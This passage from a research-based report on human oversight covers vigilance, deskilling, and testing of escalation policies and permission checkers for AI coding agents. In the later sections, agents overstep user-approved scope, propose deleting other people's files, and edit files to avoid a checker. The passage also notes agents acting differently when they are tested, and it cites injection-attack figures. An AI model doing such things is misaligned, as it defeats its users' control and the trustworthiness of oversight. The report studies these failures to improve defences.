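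Delay matters a lot when a person steers remotely, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. It matters much less when the person only gives advice, because the car doesn't depend on them to avoid a collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels only 1.4 metres during the extra 100 milliseconds of delay to the Philippines. Markey's office asks whether delay, or the lack of a US driving licence, played a part in the school-bus case. Neither seems likely, because the person was in Michigan and the bus had stopped.

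### Rules on staffing

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. States can set their own requirements, and Zoox says it trains its staff to meet California's. Other countries regulate remote assistance differently, and the United States regulates drones more strictly than cars.

| Rules | What they require of the person | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States, driverless cars | No federal standards for remote assistance | No federal limit |
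| Germany, 2021 autonomous driving law | A technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres | No fixed limit |
| China, 2023 transport ministry guidelines | A remote safety operator for fully driverless taxis in approved areas | At most three |
| United States, 2016 small-drone rules | A pilot who controls the drone | One, unless the regulator grants a waiver |

Governments revise these rules often, so a company should check the current text before relying on any of them.

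China's ratio would require 1,000 people for a fleet of 3,000 cars, compared with the 70 that Waymo had on duty. That would be plenty for the assumed blackout, even at 150 one-minute requests a minute. But a fixed ratio requires the same number of people even if the cars rarely need help, and it doesn't guarantee that those people answer requests well. With no limit on cars per person, the company decides how much risk the rest of the city should bear.

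Cummings said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed a need to regulate remote assistance. San Francisco has made more specific proposals to the state regulator. It wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test those plans in joint exercises, and share data on when and where their cars stop. A regulator could go further and set a maximum waiting time for remote assistance that a company must meet when, for example, a third of a city's traffic lights fail. The company could meet it by adding staff, running fewer cars or reducing how often its cars request help.

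## Keeping supervisors alert and skilled between handoffs

A company can have enough supervisors on duty and still get poor answers, because supervising makes people worse at it over time. Their attention fades within hours. After weeks of harmless requests they stop expecting a dangerous one, and over months they may lose the skills they need to take over. These problems need different remedies. Rest helps a tired supervisor but won't bring back a lost skill, and even a rested, skilled supervisor can miss a fault she doesn't expect.

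### Attention that fades during a shift

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The decline largely disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

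A double step lasted only a moment, so anyone looking away missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical screening image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays until someone answers it. Mackworth's result therefore applies better to someone watching live video from several vehicles than to a developer answering prompts, although Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions.

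Supervisors can also get distracted when they have too little to do. Missy Cummings and colleagues had 30 people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours in which little happened, and many were distracted for much of the time. The best performer paid attention almost throughout, but some who did nearly as well were distracted for about 30 percent of the session, apparently because they still checked back often enough.

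Cummings's earlier work suggests that supervisors should be busy no more than about 70 percent of the time, but there is no similar figure for the minimum. Between handoffs, a remote-assistance centre could give staff other work that they can drop at once. Reviewing past cases on the same screen is probably better than using their phones, since drivers holding a phone or tablet take over more slowly.

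Another option is to let people do more by hand in quiet periods, but handing them only part of a job can slow them down. In a US Air Force simulation described by Ruff and Calhoun (2013) in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, people assigned new tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes. They were faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. A second experiment with a heavier workload suggested that people in the mixed set-up lost track of what the software was doing. It therefore seems better to hand over a whole job and to make the switch obvious.

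For people who watch screens continuously, Mackworth's half hour is a reasonable starting point for shift length. His experiment is much weaker evidence for how long someone can review agents' requests. Rotating reviewers also requires a proper handoff each time, because the next person doesn't know what the agents have been doing.

### Faults too rare to expect

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, people went from missing 7 percent of targets to missing 30 percent.

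People are also more likely to miss a type of target that rarely appears. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. So a developer who refuses a risky deletion every week might still approve the first command that sends out a password file.

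Professionals have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists who later reviewed all 100 in one session missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had missed in everyday work, where the share was up to 30 percent according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

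*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from harmless items hardly changed. The direction of the shift was consistent, though its average size may be overstated because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift is partly reasonable, since if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a doubtful one is usually harmless. But it is still a bad habit when a second look costs $5 and a miss costs $10,000.

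Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded from an experiment with 60 people that wandering attention causes most of the misses (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Both explanations could be right, because someone who isn't really looking will answer "nothing there" by default. If so, breaks should help with rare faults too.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A coding tool that reports "completed without problems" after each approved command may have the same effect on the developer.

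*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Disabling the "approve" button for five seconds therefore probably won't solve the problem either. However, some misses are slips by people used to pressing the same button, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes. Giving the developer a short period to take back an approval would catch some of these slips, provided the system holds the command until the period ends.

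### Seeded cases as training

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats partly by showing screeners fake ones. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns it was a test as soon as they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to do extra training. Becker and colleagues tested whether adding fake targets like this also helps people find real ones.

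In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. A T was present in 10 percent of 250 ordinary displays. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the ordinary ones or grouped in the middle. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays in that block, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent.

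But seeding helped only with the kinds of target the researchers had seeded. When people searched for a T or an O and every seeded case contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment may explain why, since it showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently seeded letter but didn't inspect more shapes overall. A company that seeds only fake database deletions may therefore not help its supervisors spot a leaked password. The seeded cases need to cover many kinds of fault, including some that haven't happened yet.

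They also need to be fairly common. When all 50 extra displays contained a T, they raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. A developer who gets 1,000 prompts a week, one of them dangerous, would need more than 300 fake dangerous prompts to reach 25 percent. If an automatic check first cut her queue to 20 prompts, including the dangerous one, five fakes would be almost enough. Seeding is therefore much more practical after filtering. (The fake commands must never run, whatever she answers.)

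Seeding has had mixed results elsewhere. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. It also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases in breast screening detected no more cancers than having two people read each image. For a few very serious decisions, a second reviewer may be simpler than seeding, although studies disagree about how much one helps with rare targets.

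### Skills that fade when the agent does the work

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

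A trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies compared | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
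| Second measurement without AI | While doctors still used AI on other days | After AI had been removed |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one growth of 5 mm or more |
| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% inexperienced |
| Success rate afterwards, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% inexperienced |

The Polish comparison has a serious weakness. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop, but the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could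 be partly chance, since unusually good results are often followed by more ordinary ones. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise a growth in three months. They may have got used to the AI marking growths and looked less carefully on days when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. This would also explain why Pedersen and colleagues found no drop after the AI was permanently removed.

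Given the Norwegian results, a lasting drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely for experienced doctors, at least for growths of 5 mm or more. But the AI hadn't improved those doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. The results for inexperienced doctors are less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven were still learning.

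In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill is acceptable. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors can focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. This "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. That seems right, but it is hard to know in advance which skills those are.

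The effect could be larger with coding agents. A doctor using AI still carries out the whole examination, while a developer may hand over the design, the code and the tests, and so practise none of them. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about beginners, who may never learn enough to judge an agent's work.

### Manual practice and drills

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation. Some of the evidence comes from a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. Partway through, some participants did an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had never done the task by hand. This shows that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, but not how much practice people need to maintain a skill for a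 year.

It makes more sense for a developer to practise what a handoff would require than everything her agents do. To practise finding the cause of a fault in unfamiliar code, for example, she could fix one bug a week without an agent, choosing a different part of the system each time.

Rare emergencies need drills because ordinary work provides no practice for them. Her team could rehearse the stuck data transfer on a copy of the database every few months. The fault should change each time, so that people have to diagnose it instead of remembering the last answer. Driving studies give some support for drills, since even one earlier takeover made drivers faster. But those studies measured speed soon after practice, and a drill also has to improve decisions made months later. Seeded cases can't replace drills, because refusing a fake command gives no practice in repairing a database.

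### Should people review less?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think better explanations won't be enough, because reading an explanation takes the same attention and judgement that supervising wears down. They recommend enforced breaks, moving people between work with and without AI, regular unaided practice, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. These proposals draw on research in other fields, and the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents.

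The opposing view is that automatic checks should do most of the reviewing and leave people fewer, harder cases. Anthropic's experiment supports this, since its checker blocked far more dangerous commands than people refused. Stronger evidence comes from outside software, in a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent compared with the usual two readers. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, without an increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. However, a radiologist still read every image, so the trial supports reducing human review but not ending it.

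Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors scored 76 percent on written cases with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. This suggests that people can make a good system perform worse, at least on written cases.

Both sides, including Mitchell and colleagues, want software to check whatever needs no judgement, but they make different predictions about the people who remain. If supervising wears people down, supervisors should get worse at unaided work the longer they do the job, even with few requests, and those who keep practising should catch faults that the others miss. If the main problem is too many harmless requests, supervisors should catch a much larger share of faults once a filter removes most of those requests, with or without extra practice.

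Both predictions could come true at different times. A filter might improve results in its first year by making faults a larger share of the supervisor's queue, yet leave her unable to handle the hardest cases five years later, as Bainbridge's argument suggests. A company that installs automatic checks should therefore use some of the time saved for practice. The developer's 1,000 weekly prompts took about 83 minutes. If a filter leaves her 20 prompts and she spends two minutes on each, she has 43 minutes left to fix something herself.

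## Testing the escalation policy

A filter that cuts the developer's prompts from 1,000 a week to 20 helps only if the dangerous one is among the 20. She can check this before she relies on the filter, in eight steps:

1. Define which cases need a person.
2. Build a set of cases with known answers.
3. Replay logged work through the policy.
4. Count missed and unnecessary escalations.
5. Run the policy silently beside live work.
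6. Simulate surges.
7. Release the policy in stages.
8. Test again after every change of model or tools.

### Defining and labelling the cases

The first step can decide the result. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers of three coding agents in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 actions that went beyond the answer key, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. A careful person without the answer key might have approved many of them too.

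Before she labels any cases, the developer should therefore write down her rule, for example "a person must approve any deletion without a backup and any change outside the project". If a colleague labels the same fifty cases and disagrees with her about ten, the rule needs more detail.

Missing information needs its own test. Trinh and colleagues accepted an information gap for HiL-Bench only if it met seven criteria, including that it has a single correct answer and that the agent can't find or guess that answer. They then ran two checks. Models had to fail at least 95 percent of the time without the option to ask, which confirms that the agent needs the person. At least one model had to succeed close to 90 percent of the time when given all the answers, which confirms that the missing information is the main obstacle.

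Past incidents, refused requests and a random sample of ordinary work are good sources of test cases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) based each of its 69 tasks on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and used 32 versions of each instruction. The correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. The paper also scored the agents by comparing the system before and after each run, which is safer than trusting an agent's account of what it did.

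Across five combinations of model and software, agents overstepped in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction named its target exactly, 68 percent of actions were safe, compared with 9 percent when the target was vaguest. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely changed how often agents acted, which was 64.0 percent of runs with the hints and 65.5 percent without them. A developer can use a test set built from variations like these to learn both how often agents overstep and what to fix, which here is instructions that don't name their target exactly.

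### Replaying logged work

In a replay, the developer applies the policy to recorded actions without carrying them out. The developer may already have the records. According to OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, users can analyse saved sessions before they change the agent's permissions.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that replay works only when the policy decides after the agent has finished, because the decision can't change finished work. The developer can replay a thousand old code changes to see which ones a new rule would send to her. But if the rule would have stopped an agent at step 40 of a data transfer, the log of steps 41 to 90 doesn't show what would have happened instead. To find out, she has to run the task again on a copy of the database.

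Two rates summarise the result:

miss rate = cases needing a person that the policy didn't send / all cases needing a person

unnecessary rate = safe cases that the policy sent / all safe cases

One replay isn't enough if a language model makes the decision. Yang and colleagues found that when the checker in Claude Code judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

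It also helps to compare the policy with random handoffs, since sending a random 5 percent of actions to a person would catch about 5 percent of the dangerous ones. LEASH's choices beat random handoffs by 7 to 12 percentage points across the four small models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Averages can hide differences between kinds of escalation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates escalations by cause. When a question was beyond the AI, people made up for its limits but took extra time. When software had detected a frustrated customer, ratings fell further than in chats that the AI handled alone. Frustrated customers probably give low ratings whoever helps them, so this doesn't show that those escalations were a mistake.

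### Choosing how much to escalate

Most policies have an adjustable threshold, such as the confidence below which an agent calls a person. A *risk-coverage curve* shows, for each setting, the share of cases the agent would handle alone (coverage) and the error rate among those cases (risk). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with formalising this trade-off in 2010. If the agent's confidence is a reasonable guide to its mistakes, risk falls as the agent escalates more cases.

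*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives such a curve for 1,218 answers from a language model.

| Share escalated | Answers sent to a person | Errors among the rest | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 89 | 7.3% |
| 20% | 243 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 65% | 791 | 0 | 0% |

The first 243 reviews include 64 errors, or one error for every four reviews. The next 548 include only 25, or one for every 22. If a review costs $5 and the reviewer corrects every error, escalating 20 percent saves money when an error costs more than about $19. Raising the rate to 65 percent saves money only when an error costs more than about $110. If the reviewer finds just half of the errors, both thresholds double. With more points on the curve, the developer would apply the same test to each step and stop when finding the next errors would cost more than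 leaving them uncorrected.

Two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review to reach the same target. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records, such as checking whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Without any review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent with human help, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 percent of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the target. These results assume that human reviewers get 90 percent of cases right, but the study didn't measure reviewers' accuracy.

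A threshold that works on one set of cases often fails on the next, because some of its success was luck. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A policy passed only if the lower end of the estimated range for its reliability was above the target. Without a safety margin, 46 percent of policies passed, compared with 95 percent when the researchers aimed 5 percentage points above the target on the first half.

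### What 52 dangerous actions can show

Anthropic tested Claude Code's checker and published error rates for each of its two stages. The fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged and can let it through. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its own staff's agents, on real "overeager" actions, where an agent went beyond what the user had approved, and on invented attempts to leak data.

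| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first one flagged, so it can't catch anything new. It can only reduce wrong blocks by accepting more misses. Of the developer's 10,000 actions a month, 10 are dangerous. At these rates, the second stage prevents about 810 wrong blocks a month and lets through about one more dangerous action. If that action costs $10,000, the second stage is worthwhile only if a wrong block costs more than about $13. If the action costs $1,000, the threshold is about $1.30.

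A wrong block usually leads to nothing worse than a retry, so the first stage alone might be the better choice when the possible losses are very large. But an agent would then reach Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks a session, and so call the user, after about 235 harmless actions. Even with both stages, about five in six blocks would be wrong (40 wrong and 8 right) because dangerous actions are so rare.

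Anthropic's estimate of the checker's miss rate, 17 percent, is much less certain than its estimate of the wrong-block rate, 0.4 percent. The 17 percent corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, and a different 52 cases would have given a different number. A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 9 in 52, the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. A checker that really missed 9 percent would miss 9 or more of 52 cases about 4 percent of the time, and one that really missed 30 percent would miss 9 or fewer about 3 percent of the time. For the 0.4 percent, which is about 40 wrong blocks in 10,000, the interval is only 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

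What if a test finds no misses at all? If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *n* × *p* is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / number of cases

| Dangerous cases tested, none missed | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 52 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

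To show a miss rate below 0.1 percent, the developer would need about 3,000 dangerous cases and no misses. At 10 a month, collecting them from her own agents would take 25 years.

Repeating cases doesn't get around this. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts to mislead Claude Code with hidden instructions had succeeded against its newest models with the checker on. These attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If every attempt counts as independent, the success rate is probably below 0.4 percent. If only the scenarios count as independent, it could be as high as 4 percent. The true rate is likely in between, but 4 percent is the safer figure for a claim about new scenarios.

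### Cases that someone noticed, and cases that someone invented

A confidence interval does not account for bias in how the cases were chosen. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the company flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a checker to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17 percent.

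Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so the 6.6 percent is probably too optimistic. (It doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 cases, perhaps because it averages several runs.) A fairer test uses cases the checker's developer has never seen. Anthropic later ran such a test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which shared some simulated attacks and withheld others. The improved checker caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

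Invented cases tend to be too easy, since the people who write them usually make the danger obvious. The checker missed 5.7 percent of the invented data leaks and 17 percent of the real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much easier invented cases are, but a good score on them is weak evidence of good performance on real ones.

The grader can also be wrong. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), language models graded customer-service agents. In some cases, an agent correctly worked out that a customer's SIM card was locked and transferred the customer to a person because it couldn't unlock the card itself. The graders sometimes counted this as a success and sometimes as a failure. Anyone who uses such scores to choose an agent may end up with one that avoids asking for help.

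### Tests by other groups

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of Claude Code's checker, using 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. They found that 81 percent of the actions that went too far got through. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the checker, because it doesn't examine edits to files inside the project. Agents that lacked the usual command for a job often edited the underlying file instead. The checker missed 70 percent of the forbidden actions it examined and blocked 32 percent of the permitted ones.

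A test that feeds actions directly to a checker would miss this gap, so the count has to start with everything the agent does. The same caution applies to Codex, because its checker is a separate agent that reviews only actions that would cross a set boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

Yang and colleagues used the same 128 requests and got similar results in November. In the original runs, the three checkers approved 54 to 93 percent of forbidden actions. The researchers then replayed the actions, adding to each request only a statement of which objects the agent could change.

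| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, with stated limits | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, with stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a threshold can't achieve. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The statements were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and a busy developer's version would help less. Still, a few sentences about what an agent may touch seem to help more than a better checker.

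The requests were deliberately vague, so these figures measure how the checkers perform when users leave out the limits. They don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, which measures how one of the checkers performed on mistakes that Anthropic's staff noticed. The developer's rate depends on how she writes her requests, so she has to measure it herself.

Agents' own willingness to call a person varies just as widely. *Act or Escalate?* tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and worked out how accurate each had to be before it would act alone at least half the time. The threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while two models would usually escalate even when they were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold. The software around a model also affects how often it asks for help. In Ji and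 colleagues' study of vague instructions, the same model asked a question in 32 percent of runs with one program and 11 percent with another.

### Running silently beside live work

A policy that passes the replay can next run silently alongside the old one. The new policy evaluates every live action and records what it would do, while the old policy stays in effect. This shows how many requests a day the new policy would send on current work, without risk from its mistakes.

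Silent running also helps when agents behave differently in tests. Pochampally's models behaved differently even between two kinds of test, and some agents may recognise an artificial test and take more care. The developer can compare how often her agents ask questions in the test set and during similar live work. If the rates are 20 percent in the test set and 8 percent in live work, the test results don't reflect how her agents behave in live work.

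Finding missed escalations in live work is hard. Suppose the new policy would escalate 500 of a month's 10,000 actions, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. The other 2 are among the remaining 9,500, and a random sample of 200 of those has only about a 4 percent chance of including either. The supervisor will learn more by first checking the actions on which the old and new policies disagree and those that somebody later had to undo. A small random sample is still worth checking for mistakes nobody anticipated.

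But because the new policy runs silently, the agents never receive its blocks, so she can't see whether they would find a safer route or just try again.

### Simulating a surge

Replaying actions one at a time gives a fair average but doesn't show when many of them share a cause. The San Francisco blackout would have looked harmless in such a test because each car's request was reasonable by itself.

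Suppose a company has 200 agents and two supervisors. Each agent sends a request every eight hours on average, and each request takes three minutes. The supervisors are then busy about 62 percent of the time, and a replay that spreads the requests at random will show short waits. Now suppose the login service fails and all 200 agents ask for help at once. That is ten hours of work, split between two people, so the last agent waits five hours. If the system merges the requests into one, a supervisor can answer it in three minutes.

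A surge test should keep the original times of the requests and add failures that affect many agents together, since logs from quiet months may contain none. A failed login service, an expired password and a more cautious model update are good first choices. The company should record the longest wait and how many agents used their safe fallback, and check whether those fallbacks interfered with each other. It should also switch off the alert channel in one run to measure how long anyone takes to notice that no requests are arriving.

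### Releasing in stages and testing again

Anthropic first offered the checker as an option and made it the default for its own staff. In August 2026 it became the default for individual and small-team plans, while large companies still had to switch it on. A developer might likewise start with one agent on work she can easily undo. After 300 tasks without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent by the rule of three. That may be enough for drafts but not for customer data.

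Randomly assigning agents to the old or new policy makes the two easier to compare. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which random assignment would have prevented.

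A test result applies only to the system that took the test. Chatrath and colleagues suggest matching the retest to the change:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The target, or the cost of a review | Recalculate the threshold from existing records |
| The definition of a good result | Score the old records again, if they contain enough detail |
| The model, its tools or the kind of work | Run the agents again |

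If the developer picks a new threshold after seeing the test results, she needs new cases to test it, because she used the old ones to choose it.

Even an obvious upgrade to the checker's model needs the full test. Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's checker with a newer and stronger one, and misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. They fell because the new model refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, not because the model judged actions better. Wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 among 224 permitted actions.

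## Testing the supervisors and the whole system

An escalation policy can send the developer every dangerous command and still fail if she approves them. A company therefore has to test its supervisors as well as its escalation policy. Nobody can observe a supervisor's readiness directly, and each of the usual measures misses part of it.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
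| Questions while a simulation is frozen | What she knows at that moment | Whether she would act on it |
| Questions during work | How quickly she can find or recall a fact | What she would have checked unprompted |
| Takeover time plus quality of action | How fast and how well she steps in | Whether a good result was luck |
| Seeded faults in real shifts | Her detection rate | Kinds of fault that nobody seeded |
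| Workload ratings | How hard the work feels | Careless approvals that took no effort |
| Gaze and physiological signals | Where she looks and how strained she is | Whether she understands what she sees |

### Asking people what they know

The best-studied measure is Mica Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays and asks about all three levels of awareness, as in Kaber and Endsley's experiment with the drifting boxes. In a flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each. To test the developer, the tester could pause all five agents, blank her screen and ask which ones were running, which was changing data that customers use, and which would need her next.

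In the *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM), the tester asks one question at a time while the work continues, and the person can put it off until she has a free moment. She can still see her displays, so the tester records how long she takes to answer as well as whether she is right. The questions have to fit the job. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* broke down the work of controllers who direct an airport's traffic remotely into steps and labeled each as perceiving, understanding or predicting.

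Freezing works badly outside a simulator. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that SAGAT's interruptions are a problem in real traffic. Desk work is easier to interrupt. In a military exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire popped up on staff members' screens twice a day, and the exercise paused until they had answered. The questionnaire appeared at set times, so anyone who noticed the pattern could prepare.

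*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well but that SAGAT was better at detecting differences. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports the figures. SAGAT detected a difference researchers expected, for example between two displays, in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, while SPAM did so in 64 percent. SPAM also hurt performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, and SAGAT in none of 11, although some other reviews consider SAGAT intrusive.

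SAGAT's score rises to 94 percent in the 64 studies that used it as intended. However, studies had to have enough participants to be included, and larger studies detect more differences with any measure. Endsley was also comparing her own method with a competing one.

Researchers disagree about what the two methods measure. Endsley's review found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, despite the concern that hiding the screen might reward a good memory. SPAM scores tend to vary with workload, perhaps because busy people take longer to look things up. People can also postpone a SPAM question until a calm moment, which may inflate their scores. Still, a developer can look up almost anything about her agents, so knowing where to look is a large part of what she needs. SPAM may therefore suit her job better, while SAGAT suits a remote operator who has to keep a moving scene in mind.

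A second dispute is about how strongly either score correlates with performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined 38 of the papers that Endsley used. She had given a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, and had left clearly non-significant correlations out of her averages. A typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29 and the three tests are independent, such a paper has about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one significant correlation.

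The average correlation was 0.46 with this selection and 0.29 when Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 reported correlations. Situation awareness accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in performance by the first figure and 8 percent by the second. Endsley's reason for the selection was that not all awareness is relevant to every task, which is true. But researchers have to decide what is relevant before they see the results, or they could dismiss any result that contradicts the theory as irrelevant. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate positive association.

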